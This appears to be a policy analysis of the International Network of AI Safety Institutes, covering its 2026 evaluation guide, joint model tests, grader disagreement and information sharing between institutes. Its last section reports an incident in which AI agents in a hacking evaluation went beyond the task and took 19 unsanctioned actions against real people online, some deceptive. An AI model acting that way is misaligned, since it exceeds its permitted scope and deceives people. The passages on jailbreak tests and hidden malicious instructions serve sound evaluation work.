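The researchers asked NIST to make reliability a fifth design principle. The Network did not add it to the principles in its own guide, although it advises testers to repeat each question and cites the Princeton research as further reading on agents. The Network didn't necessarily reject the proposal, since the researchers had sent it to NIST. But this shows the limits of the defence, because a comment on the American draft had no guaranteed route to the other nine members, and NIST did not plan to publish the comments it received.

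The timing made such a route less likely. According to the Network's bibliography, the drafters consulted many of their online sources on 27 March, four days before the American comment period closed. That date is not wholly reliable, since the bibliography also gives it as the access date for a Singaporean document from 20 May. But the drafters had apparently started before NIST could have considered all the comments, and in July they were still citing the initial draft.

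The next guide may follow the same pattern. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August NIST released a draft on how organisations can build their own evaluations, a subject the Network's guide leaves out. NIST (2026) accepted comments until 6 October. If the Network takes up the subject, an American text will again already exist.

### What the members left out

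The guide covers existing tests that software can grade. It does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results, and it excludes several other kinds of evaluation.

| Excluded test | What it would show | Where the guide sends readers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Whether a model can use tools to complete a long task | The American draft, a non-profit's protocol and two research papers |
| Safeguards | Whether an attacker can get round a model's protections | Nowhere |
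| Propensity | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way | Nowhere |
| Human uplift | Whether a model helps a person more than, say, an internet search | Advice from a research institute |
| Expert ability | Whether a model can do specialist work at a professional level | Nowhere |

These exclusions matter a great deal because a hacking quiz graded by software is a poor way to measure what makes a model dangerous. A model may know how to break into a computer network, but whether it is dangerous depends on whether it can carry out the attack, whether it would do so unasked, whether its safeguards would stop it, and how much it would help a criminal who already had other tools.

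Requiring every member to accept a common text can by itself shorten it. Suppose an office drafts 20 rules and each of ten members has a 95% chance of accepting each rule, independently of the others. All ten will accept a given rule only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the office can expect to lose about eight rules, even though each member accepts 19 on average. If eight acceptances were enough, nearly all the rules would pass. Real objections tend to fall on the same few rules, so unanimity would usually eliminate fewer rules than this.

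The members left out agents, which made their scope narrower than the Americans'. NIST describes its draft as covering both language models and agent systems, and the Network refers readers to that draft for agents. American dominance therefore can't explain the omission. The members may have disagreed about agents or simply wanted to finish the easier part first. Their own explanation is that new outside testers will probably begin with automated tests.

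Disagreement more plausibly explains why the stage on reporting is missing. In February the members had agreed on the basic contents of a report but not on templates or disclosure. The July guide contains advice on logs and uncertainty but no section on reports, so the settled points may have been left out along with the disputed ones. A central office could have written up the settled points and listed the rest as unresolved.

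The lack of advice on languages is harder to explain. UK AISI listed among the points of consensus that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them. The July guide mentions languages in its opening line but gives no advice on testing in them. No member is on record as objecting. Institutes that need such advice, like the one in the earlier example with 40 questions in its language, probably have less time to draft it. The omission therefore seems more likely to result from unequal capacity than from a veto.

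Within its scope, though, the text is not especially watered down. It often asks evaluators only to "consider" something, which is almost impossible to get wrong, but it also contains rules that a tester can clearly break. For example, it tells testers to keep their logs, to check automated judges against human judgments, and not to report scores on the questions used for tuning. Members who wanted only harmless phrases would not have included these rules.

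The institutes also left some questions open after one of them had proposed an answer. For example, the guide does not settle what a tester with little money should do first. By the time of the Seoul meeting, the French institute had published its own advice on this, and UK AISI presented it alongside the guide. Publishing separately lets a member take a position without waiting for nine others, but readers then have to decide whether the French advice is best practice or one institute's opinion.

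Governments have accepted a bolder arrangement elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) had an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. That suits a review of the evidence, which governments only have to read. Guidance that institutes are supposed to use needs more consent, or they may ignore it. As a compromise, the office could keep a disputed rule and print the names of the members that don't accept it.

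### Seven months

The Network took about seven months from the San Diego meeting to the finished guide. That is fast by the standards of international organisations, and less than half the OECD's minimum of 18 months for a typical chemical test method.

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) predicted this kind of advantage before the Network first met. Fort compared three ways for institutes to help set standards. A group of countries that had signed the Seoul declaration would be quick and expert but have little legitimacy elsewhere. Talks that included China would be moderately quick and have moderate legitimacy. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two worldwide standards organisations, would have the widest acceptance but be slow, since it typically revises its standards only every five years. Fort suggested that the Seoul signatories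 could write standards first and submit them to the joint committee later.

Seven months is still a long time in AI. While the members were drafting, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and, according to NIST, the American institute evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download. On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai released another downloadable model, GLM-5.2, which the institute also evaluated.

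Suppose the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months. Models would then handle tasks about 3.4 times as long after seven months, about 23 times as long after 18 months (the OECD's lower figure), and about 500 times as long after three years. Nobody should expect a steady trend to continue that long, but guidance on how much time and computing power to give an agent would be out of date well before an OECD-style procedure was complete.

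Some guidance ages more slowly. The rule against tuning on the final questions will be as good in 2030 as it is now. The Network also avoided recommending particular test sets, so its guide won't become useless when the best models score close to 100% on today's tests. The Network finished the guide quickly partly because it chose advice that was never very urgent.

The best defence of the narrow scope is that ten institutes that had never written a guide together now have one, and they can use the same process for a harder subject. The next subject is agents, which members have already tested together. If that guide also takes seven months, counted from the Seoul meeting, it will arrive in February 2027. A second narrow text would be harder to justify.

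Even the first guide seems to have been finished in a hurry. Its glossary calls preregistration "best practice". Preregistration means writing down and approving the plan for a test before starting work on the model. But the guidance itself never uses the term, so a tester who skips the glossary will miss it. A permanent office with one careful editor would probably have caught this, though the guide would have taken a few more days.

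### Who drafted it and who objected?

NAAIMES credits the guide to its members and names no drafters. Each page is marked "OFFICIAL", a label British and Australian civil servants put on routine documents, and the spelling is British. Since Britain had said it would lead the work, British officials probably assembled the text, but it is unclear who wrote which part.

Other international AI texts disclose more about who wrote them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in the same month, lists its contributors at the front. Readers can then see whether most of them came from companies or a few countries. Naming contributors can also make officials more cautious, because someone who signs a text may have to defend it at home.

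The public record contains no earlier drafts of the Network's guide, no members' comments and no list of objections. It doesn't show whether anyone argued for including agents, who decided to leave out reporting, or whether the smaller members replied to drafts. Companies attended the San Diego meeting, but their influence on the guide is unknown. The British and American announcements don't mention a public comment period for the guide.

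Readers therefore cannot tell how far the guide reflects real agreement. All ten members may have checked it closely and found little to change. It is equally possible that two or three wrote it and the rest were too busy to object. The Coordinator could settle this with little effort by publishing a table of each comment, the member that made it, and the drafters' reply, and by showing which members sent no comments.

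## Can different institutes produce comparable results?

Having several institutes evaluate the same model and comparing their scores is a more direct way to find out how far they agree than looking at who drafted the July 2026 guide. The Network has published three joint tests since November 2024.

| Joint test | Leaders | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 14 for the multilingual questions |
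| Language test, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan; UK for hacking | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B); only Mistral Large for hacking | Up to 699 prompts per language on harmful requests; two sets of hacking tasks | 10; Japanese and Korean versions of the hacking tasks |
| Agent test, July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK for hacking | Two unnamed models for each part | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks | 9 for fraud and leaks |

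The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also lists Japan as a leader of the agent test. The United States did not take part in the test.

Two technical papers from January 2026 describe tests from 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers the language test except for its hacking part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers all of the agent test. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recorded each institute's part in the three exercises and found no later exercise.

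### Three scores for one model

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean evaluators tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. They met weekly and recorded their settings. At least two of the test sets were probably too easy for the model, but the evaluators mainly wanted to learn how to test together.

For the maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes even used the same eight examples. For reading comprehension, the three institutes followed the same broad plan but wrote their own prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these scores, in per cent:

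| Institute | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, then 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Singapore's first maths score was 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to the software that picks the final answer out of the model's text and to the limit on how long that text could be. After they fixed the code, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2.

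The gap in reading scores came from how the evaluators chose to prompt the model, not from a bug. The American evaluators had the model reason before it answered and spent extra time on detailed instructions, while the others gave it basic instructions. None of the scores is wrong. An institute that wants to know how well the model serves an ordinary user might report 73%, and one that wants to know the best the model can do should report 83%.

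The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages and found it much weaker in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. But the examples of reasoning in its prompts were all in English, which may explain part of the gap.

### How large a gap is too large?

Two institutes can do everything the same way and still get different scores, because each tests only a sample of tasks. Before they look for another cause, they need to know whether chance could explain the gap.

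In this invented example, institutes A and B each draw their own random sample of 200 tasks from the same large pool. The model solves 60% of A's tasks and 72% of B's. The standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so:

- A's standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200), or about 3.5 points.
- B's standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 200), or about 3.2 points.

Metrologists, whose national institutes recognise one another's measurements under a formal arrangement, compare laboratories with a consistency score:

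E = |difference| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

U is each laboratory's uncertainty, here twice the standard error, or about 6.9 points for A and 6.3 for B. The square root is about 9.4 points, so E is 12 / 9.4, or about 1.28. If the institutes' results differed only by chance, E would exceed 1 in about 5% of comparisons and 1.28 in about 1%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and A and B should compare their protocols.

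They start by running each protocol on both samples.

| | A's protocol | B's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| A's tasks | 60% | 71% |
| B's tasks | 61% | 72% |

Changing the tasks moves the score by one point, while changing the protocol moves it by 11, so most of the gap comes from the protocol. B then regrades A's saved answers with its own software, which takes little work because nobody has to run the model again. It accepts ten answers that A's software had rejected, which raises A's score to 65%. Finally, A reruns its tasks with B's higher limit on answer length, and the model solves 12 more. Grading thus explains about five points and the length limit about six. The split is approximate because a grader may also reject an answer for being cut off, in which case the two causes overlap.

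The score can mislead. If A and B had tested only 50 tasks each, the same 12-point gap would give an E of 0.64, and they might conclude that they agreed. An institute can therefore look consistent by testing very few tasks. If all ten institutes compared scores, about two of the 45 pairs would exceed 1 by chance alone. The formula also assumes that the samples are independent. When both institutes use the same questions, chance in the selection of questions affects them equally, and they learn more by comparing the answers question by question.

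The Network did not publish consistency scores for the pilot, but its figures are enough for a rough calculation if the ± values are standard errors. For reading, the British and American scores give an E of about 9.4, so chance explains almost none of the gap. For maths, E is about 1.0 even after the debugging. The members called the final maths results "aligned", which is fair in practice because few decisions would depend on a gap of 1.6 points, but the two institutes may still have been doing something differently.

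### Translators and graders

For the language test, Singapore used its own software to run the same prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Another model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Native speakers at the institutes then checked the answers, and their verdicts were final.

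On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, against 73.7% of the other's. Since both models faced the same prompts and graders, most of that gap presumably came from the models. Answers in other languages were slightly less safe than those in English. Vij and colleagues found that when an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different verdicts, over 80% of the cases reflected real differences in what the model had written, and the rest came from the people grading.

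A bad translation can also change an answer, so the model may not have caused all of the 80%. Canada's evaluators, who handled Cantonese, found that machine translation often mixed in Mandarin. They also found prompts that no longer tested what they were supposed to. For example, asking a model to copy T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* doesn't test whether it respects copyright in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016.

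Translating tasks for agents was harder still, because the tools they use, such as a program for sending email, also contain text. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent can't find the person and fails. One model scored eight points safer in Farsi than in English on leaks of sensitive information. Canada's evaluators suspected that the model was just bad at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

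The automated graders also introduced differences. In the language test, the automated grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. It often accepted answers because they included a warning. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the model mentioned the law but also explained what the test would need. The automated grader accepted this answer, but the human grader rejected it.

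The evaluators used two judges in the agent test. One disagreed with humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The tasks and models had changed since the language test, so nobody can say exactly how much harder agents are to grade.

A 20% rate of disagreement can leave a model's overall score unchanged or move it by 20 points, depending on whether the errors cancel out. In Farsi, one judge's errors were mostly too lenient on a fraud task and more often too strict than too lenient on a leak task. An institute that checked only the judge's total score could miss both problems.

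Human graders disagreed with one another too. They weren't sure whether sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name was a leak. Some gave a verdict on almost every task, while others often marked tasks as impossible to assess. This may explain why the paper by Seah and colleagues gives two pass rates for the same model in English, 57% in the Canadian contribution and 60% in the French one. Both figures would be right if Canada counted all 156 tasks and France left out eight that nobody could assess.

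The pass rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Some tasks came from a malicious user, some were innocent but contained a hidden malicious instruction, and others were innocent but easy to handle carelessly. Refusing counted as a pass on a malicious task but as a failure on an innocent one, so a model that refuses everything would look safer on a test set with more malicious tasks. The French evaluators recommended a separate pass rate for each of the three types.

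### What changes an agent's score

In the hacking part of the agent test, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office gave two models 119 puzzles. In each puzzle, an agent has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. Forty puzzles came from Cybench, a test set for professionals, and 79 from an easier set called Intercode. The agents tried each puzzle ten times. The three institutes started from the same setup, and each then changed different settings while keeping the rest fixed.

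| What they changed | What happened to success rates |
|---|---|
| Test set | By far the largest effect: one model solved about 67% on Intercode and 10% on Cybench |
| Model | Model E usually beat Model F, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped slightly |
| Randomness of the output ("temperature") | More randomness hurt one of the models |
| Instructions in the prompt | No significant effect |
| Removing one tool | No significant effect |
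| Doubling the limit on tokens, the pieces of text a model processes | Almost no extra successes |

This is reassuring about prompts, tools and token limits, but only for these two models on these puzzles. In the pilot, prompts and token limits had mattered a great deal. The tool experiment was also a weak test, because when the evaluators removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents ran Python from the command line instead. On Intercode, this took one model 13 times as many tokens and the other 120 times as many, so an institute with a tight token limit would probably have seen its scores fall.

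When the evaluators raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%. Model F's score barely changed, perhaps because its evaluators had also switched on two other settings that rule out unlikely words. Two institutes that agree only on temperature may therefore be running different tests. Reporting can also go wrong. The detailed results show Model E scoring lower at higher temperatures, but the summary of key findings swaps the two models.

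The number of attempts also affected how certain the results were. On about half of the Intercode puzzles, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The fraud and leak tasks ran only once for each model and language, so their results are less certain.

Some failures had little to do with the models. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. Both models failed one puzzle all ten times, and the evaluators found that the agents couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. In another puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A more capable model could have worked around most of these faults, so they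 may have made weaker models look worse than they were.

### What a central office can fix

After the pilot, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed on the prompts for their next hacking tasks before anyone started. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this shortened the review and made it easier to compare answers across languages. Before every joint test, a central office could draw the sample, write the prompts, and supply the grading software and a common form for reporting results. Institutes A and B would then have used the same grader and length limit, and probably would not have seen a 12-point gap.

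An office could also keep the questions secret, so that developers couldn't train their models on them. NIST began a similar program for the United States in July, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Outsiders submit models or test data, and NIST runs the models on hidden questions with common metrics and scoring. To do the same, an office for the Network would need computing power and skilled staff, and members would have to trust it with their questions.

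In the language test, Singapore already did much of what a central secretariat would do. It ran the models in every language, wrote the guide for human graders and supplied a calculator for the results. This is an efficient way to compare languages, but it doesn't show whether ten institutes would get the same score if each ran the test itself.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, and found no record of Canada or Kenya running one in any exercise. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. For the agent test, Kenya wrote ten tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading rules, so nobody knows whether the Kenyan institute would have got the same results if it had run the tasks itself.

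Most of the evidence on that point comes from the pilot, which compared three of the stronger institutes on easy test sets. In the language test, Japan and Australia repeated Singapore's work in Japanese and Mandarin, with slightly different hosting. In the hacking part of the agent test, the three institutes divided the settings among themselves instead of all running the same experiments. This let them study more settings, but comparing institutes requires some deliberate duplication.

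### What peers can find

When a central office sets the protocol, every institute repeats any mistakes in it. Suppose a model can solve 80% of the tasks, but a bug in the shared software turns a tenth of its successes into failures. Every institute reports about 72%, and E is close to zero even though the results are wrong. If only one of two institutes had the bug, they would report 72% and 80%. With 400 tasks each, E would be about 1.3, and they would look for the cause.

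The misnamed file was an error of this kind. Every institute that used those instructions would have had the same problem. Comparing their scores would not have revealed it, so the evaluators needed to read the transcripts.

French evaluators found a weakness in the common protocol's prompt for automated judges. The judges had to decide whether a task was malicious and then whether the agent had handled it safely, even though the evaluators already knew which tasks were malicious. The judges could also get the first question wrong, and one treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. France wrote a prompt without that question and tried it on a complete run with a different model. The evaluators also added a question about whether the tools had worked, because an agent that fails to commit fraud only because a tool is broken has not behaved safely.

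Singapore might have spotted the problem by itself, but someone who wrote a prompt usually knows what it was supposed to do, and so is less likely to notice what it actually does. In peer review, another institute has to understand the prompt well enough to use it or challenge it. The language test had a similar check. Its automated results looked fairly consistent across languages until native speakers read the answers.

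The argument for keeping several evaluators also applies to companies. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask AI developers to bring in several outside organisations and let them share how their conclusions differ. An agreed score can hide an important disagreement if the evaluators don't also report those differences.

The institutes could compare their results and also learn from each other's methods if each ran a joint test twice on the same questions, once with the common protocol and once with its own. If their scores differed under the common protocol, an institute probably ran it wrongly or hosted the model differently. If the scores differed only under their own protocols, the cause would be a difference in method, such as better elicitation, which the others could learn from. This would roughly double the cost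 of running the model. A small institute could use its own protocol on only a quarter of the questions, but it would then detect only large differences.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues want every participant in a joint test to have direct access to the model and to lead at least one part of the work. This would make the results more comparable, as well as being fairer. Kenya's evaluators are better placed than Singapore's to notice that a judge model misreads Kiswahili, but to find out why, they must be able to change its prompt and rerun it.

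### What the members have agreed

Three of the members' eight points of agreement from February 2026, which NIST called a "preliminary consensus", concern clear reporting and languages. According to the other five, in the list by UK AISI, evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they develop it;
- explain their methods and choices so that others can repeat the work;
- choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use;
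- check quality, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short;
- estimate uncertainty and make the test resemble real use.

Several of these points address problems that arose in the joint tests. If the three institutes in the pilot had first agreed whether to measure best or ordinary performance, their reading scores would probably have been closer. Testers found the pilot's grading problem and the misnamed file by reading transcripts.

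But none of the eight principles specifies how many times to repeat a task, how often a judge may disagree with humans, or how large a gap between institutes should trigger an investigation. Institutes A and B could follow all eight and still report 60% and 72%. Their reports would help them find the cause, but only if somebody compared the reports and had time to rerun the test. A central office could propose specific numbers, and peers could test whether they were sensible.

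The members' five open questions include what to do first when money is short and whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. Both affect comparability, because institutes with different ideas of the danger will choose different tasks, and a consistency score is meaningless when institutes have measured different things.

A short compulsory section in the disputed report template would make scores much more comparable. It could cover the test version, the number of tasks and attempts, the prompts and settings, the grading method, and how the evaluators counted tasks that nobody could assess. The rest of the template could vary with the type of evaluation.

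The members agree that institutes should evaluate whole AI systems as well as models, but they have not agreed on how. A system might include the model, its tools, its safeguards and sometimes other agents, and two institutes can set up each of these differently. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, calls the situation "a mess" and says that each step from models to systems to groups of agents adds sources of variation.

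Evaluators still have to settle how much they should disclose. In the pilot, the institutes found the cause of the maths gap by sharing their code and logs. Sharing was easy because anyone could download the model and the questions were school maths. If two institutes disagreed about whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, they might be unable to share the transcripts that would explain the gap.

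## What can institutes share with one another?

Peer review and a central secretariat both depend on members disclosing what they know. Reviewers need a description of a method before they can question it, and a secretariat can't compare submissions that omit important details.

### From software to secrets

An institute that tests whether a new model can break into computer networks can safely share the software that runs the test and general advice, such as to read the logs. The tasks are riskier to share, because a developer may train its next model on them, deliberately or not, and some contain knowledge a criminal could use. The elicitation technique would help anyone who wanted to use the model in real attacks. Competitors could use a result on an unreleased model to judge how far its developer has got. If the institute finds that the model can get into systems its government relies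 on, the security services may not want even allies to know.

The order is only rough, because whether an institute can share something depends as much on the level of detail as on the subject. An institute may be able to pass on a one-line result but not the transcript behind it.

A secretariat can write useful general guidance from the harmless material alone. Peer reviewers need the riskier material more than a secretariat does, because they are supposed to find out why one institute elicited more capability from a model than another did.

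### What should the British and American institutes share?

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers the two institutes with the most to disclose, both of which are in countries with leading AI companies.

Thurnherr gives two reasons for institutes to share, besides reducing duplicated work and conflicting demands on companies. If institutes agree on methods, a developer gains less by moving to the country with the weakest standards. Openness also shows other governments that the two countries take their responsibility seriously, which could make later cooperation easier.

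The main arguments against sharing are that companies may stop volunteering their secrets if institutes pass them around, and that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Even a leaked test result can point a rival towards research it hadn't thought of.

Thurnherr turns these risks into two questions. Might the information include something that belongs to a company? Could a leak help someone build more capable AI or harm national security? If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information with the Network by default. If either is a clear yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might tell a trusted ally. They should decide all other cases individually.

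Institutes can easily share evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an incident and lessons about running an institute. It is less clear whether they can share detailed evaluation methods and results on released models. They do not use the Network to share results on unreleased models, access to those models or detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

The two questions are simple enough for a busy official to use, but they cover only the danger of sharing, not how useful it would be. A minor result on an unreleased model therefore gets the same answer as a result that would let nine other governments prepare for an attack. The proposal also starts from British and American interests, and an institute in Kenya might well set different limits on what to share. Thurnherr calls the framework provisional and says it would need frequent revision, for instance if the institutes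 gained the power to compel companies to share information.

The risk of leaks is a reason to prefer a central office. Suppose each body that holds a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. An institute that tells nine peers then faces a 17% chance of a leak (1 − 0.98⁹), against 2% if it tells only the office. One breach of the office could expose the secrets of all ten members, but on average 0.2 members' secrets would leak each year through the office, compared with about 1.7 through peers. The office would attract more attackers than any one institute, but its chance of a leak would have to rise to about 17% before it lost its advantage.

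### The Canadian case for openness

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default and withhold information only for a good reason. At a minimum, they should publish the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. Few institutes would want to disclose that they hope to test the same developer's next model, though this is a conflict of interest.

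The Canadian institute accepts three reasons for secrecy: the test data contains dangerous knowledge, the techniques would help attackers, or developers might train on the questions. Evaluators who withhold dangerous data can still explain how they built and checked the data set, and perhaps add harmless made-up examples. To prevent training on the questions, evaluators have to withhold a large share of them, because developers can use published questions to generate similar training material.

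Withheld questions also help institutes detect the problem. Suppose an institute randomly chooses 300 of its 400 questions to publish and withholds the other 100. A year later, a new model answers 80% of the published questions correctly and 65% of the withheld ones. The standard error of the difference is about 5.3 points, so chance would produce a gap this large about once in 200 times. The institute can share that finding without revealing any withheld questions. It could also run another institute's prompts on the withheld questions, so that institute can compare methods without seeing the questions.

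How much to disclose depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the results, developers may need every detail of a weakness to fix it, and trusted bodies get a level of detail in between. The Canadian AI Safety Institute names the Network's members among the bodies that could securely receive methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. This allows more sharing than Thurnherr's framework does.

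| Information | Thurnherr: share with the Network? | Canadian AI Safety Institute: who should get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software and general methods | Yes, by default | Everyone |
| Test items | Case by case | The public gets some; only vetted recipients get dangerous ones |
| Elicitation techniques | Case by case | Trusted bodies, if the techniques could help attackers |
| Results on unreleased models | Not before release; case by case afterwards | No separate rule |
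| Findings that touch national security | No, though perhaps a trusted ally | Trusted bodies, under controls |

The Canadian approach would give peer reviewers much more material. It is weakest for unreleased models, where the developer's wishes matter most.

### When the developer decides

Most institutes rely on voluntary agreements with developers. Canada's institute, for example, has a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian company Cohere, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*.

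Such an agreement can deter an institute from sharing results even where it doesn't forbid sharing, because the developer could be less forthcoming next time. If an institute values future access 20 times as much as what it gains from sharing one result, it should withhold the result whenever sharing carries more than a 5% chance of losing access.

The institutes could reduce this risk by settling the terms before testing begins. An agreement might allow an institute to give the Network a short summary on the day of release, and to warn other members earlier if it found a serious danger. A developer could refuse such a clause and favour an institute that didn't ask for one, so the institutes would do better if they all asked for the same clause. A central office could draft this common clause well.

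Unequal access is harder to fix. The EU spent months asking for a model that the British institute had already tested. Meanwhile, European evaluators could have read a British report on the model and asked sensible questions, but they couldn't have rerun the tests. If only two institutes have tested a model, they are the only fully informed reviewers of each other's work. The other eight institutes have to trust their results, as would a central secretariat without access.

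Even after a model is released, institutes may still be unable to test the same system. In some hacking tests, developers let the British institute switch off filters that stay on for ordinary customers. An institute that later buys access to the model has to test it with those filters on, and may get a lower score however good its elicitation is.

Some governments have made bilateral arrangements. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership in October 2026 under which they will share information on the risks and abilities of advanced models and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Staff exchanges look especially promising because a visiting evaluator could read sensitive transcripts without the transcripts leaving the building, if the developer agreed. But governments make such arrangements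 most easily when they already trust each other.

In late November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader offer, to open up the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). This could help weaker members a great deal, but access to an American company's unreleased model is not Britain's to give.

### The Paris Declaration

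On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France held a meeting of about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The meeting produced a declaration that would make some sharing routine.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. They also agree to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing tools, protocols for attacking a model's safeguards, risk assessments and test results. They recognise that the Network can help make methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions.

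A small institute could gain a lot from this, because it would find other institutes' results in one place and one format without having to ask for them. The format could also serve as the report template that the Network's members haven't agreed on.

Each signatory will presumably decide for itself which results are "non-sensitive", which could make the repository misleading. If institutes run ten tests, find a dangerous ability in three and withhold those three results, visitors to the repository will see only the seven reassuring ones. Listing every test, with its date and the reason for withholding any result, would correct that impression. If even the model's name is secret, the entry could wait until the model is released.

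Sources differ on who signed. The Dutch government lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts ten companies but only six countries, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Leaders of all three took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so these countries may have signed after the first announcement.

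Even the longer list of signatories includes only four of the Network's ten members. Australia, the EU, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States are not on it, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion. Stanciuc adds that Google, Meta and China had not signed either. The Network can hardly run the repository as a joint project if most of its members haven't agreed to contribute.

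The American companies' signatures partly make up for this. The companies promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". That wording leaves their current agreements with institutes unchanged, including any limits on sharing.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The French communiqué also gives no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The complaint is fair, but it matters less for the common format than for getting signatories to report their own failures promptly. The text is weakest on such reporting, since the signatories only "recognize the value" of common incident categories and timely warnings,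 and will explore whether a new mechanism would help.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

The British institute had such a failure in the summer of 2026. Its evaluators gave AI agents a hacking challenge in a simulated network and ran it 122 times across seven models. To see the most the models could do, they had left internet access on and, with the developers' consent, turned off some safeguards. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, some of them attempts to deceive people. The institute found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

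The actions began on 25 July. The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute published its account on 4 August, after telling the company whose platform the agents used. It was also in contact with other affected parties, was investigating with the two developers, and planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The institute doesn't mention telling the Network, though it may have done so privately.

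Another institute planning a similar test would have wanted the details quickly. The behaviour occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate differed between models. It occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures need care because the runs weren't independent, as some agents used material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

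Neither of the two invented nine-month cycles would have handled this well.

| | What happened | Peer review | Central office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it? | The developers, those affected, then the public | The other nine institutes | The office, then the other nine |
| How soon? | Publicly, seven days after discovery | At the September meeting of heads, or at the next review in July 2027 | Within a day or two if members must report incidents; otherwise in the next submissions, in early 2027 |
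| When could a common rule follow? | No date | September 2027, after a full review | September 2027, or earlier by a special vote |
| Who can make other institutes change? | Nobody in the Network | Nobody | Nobody |

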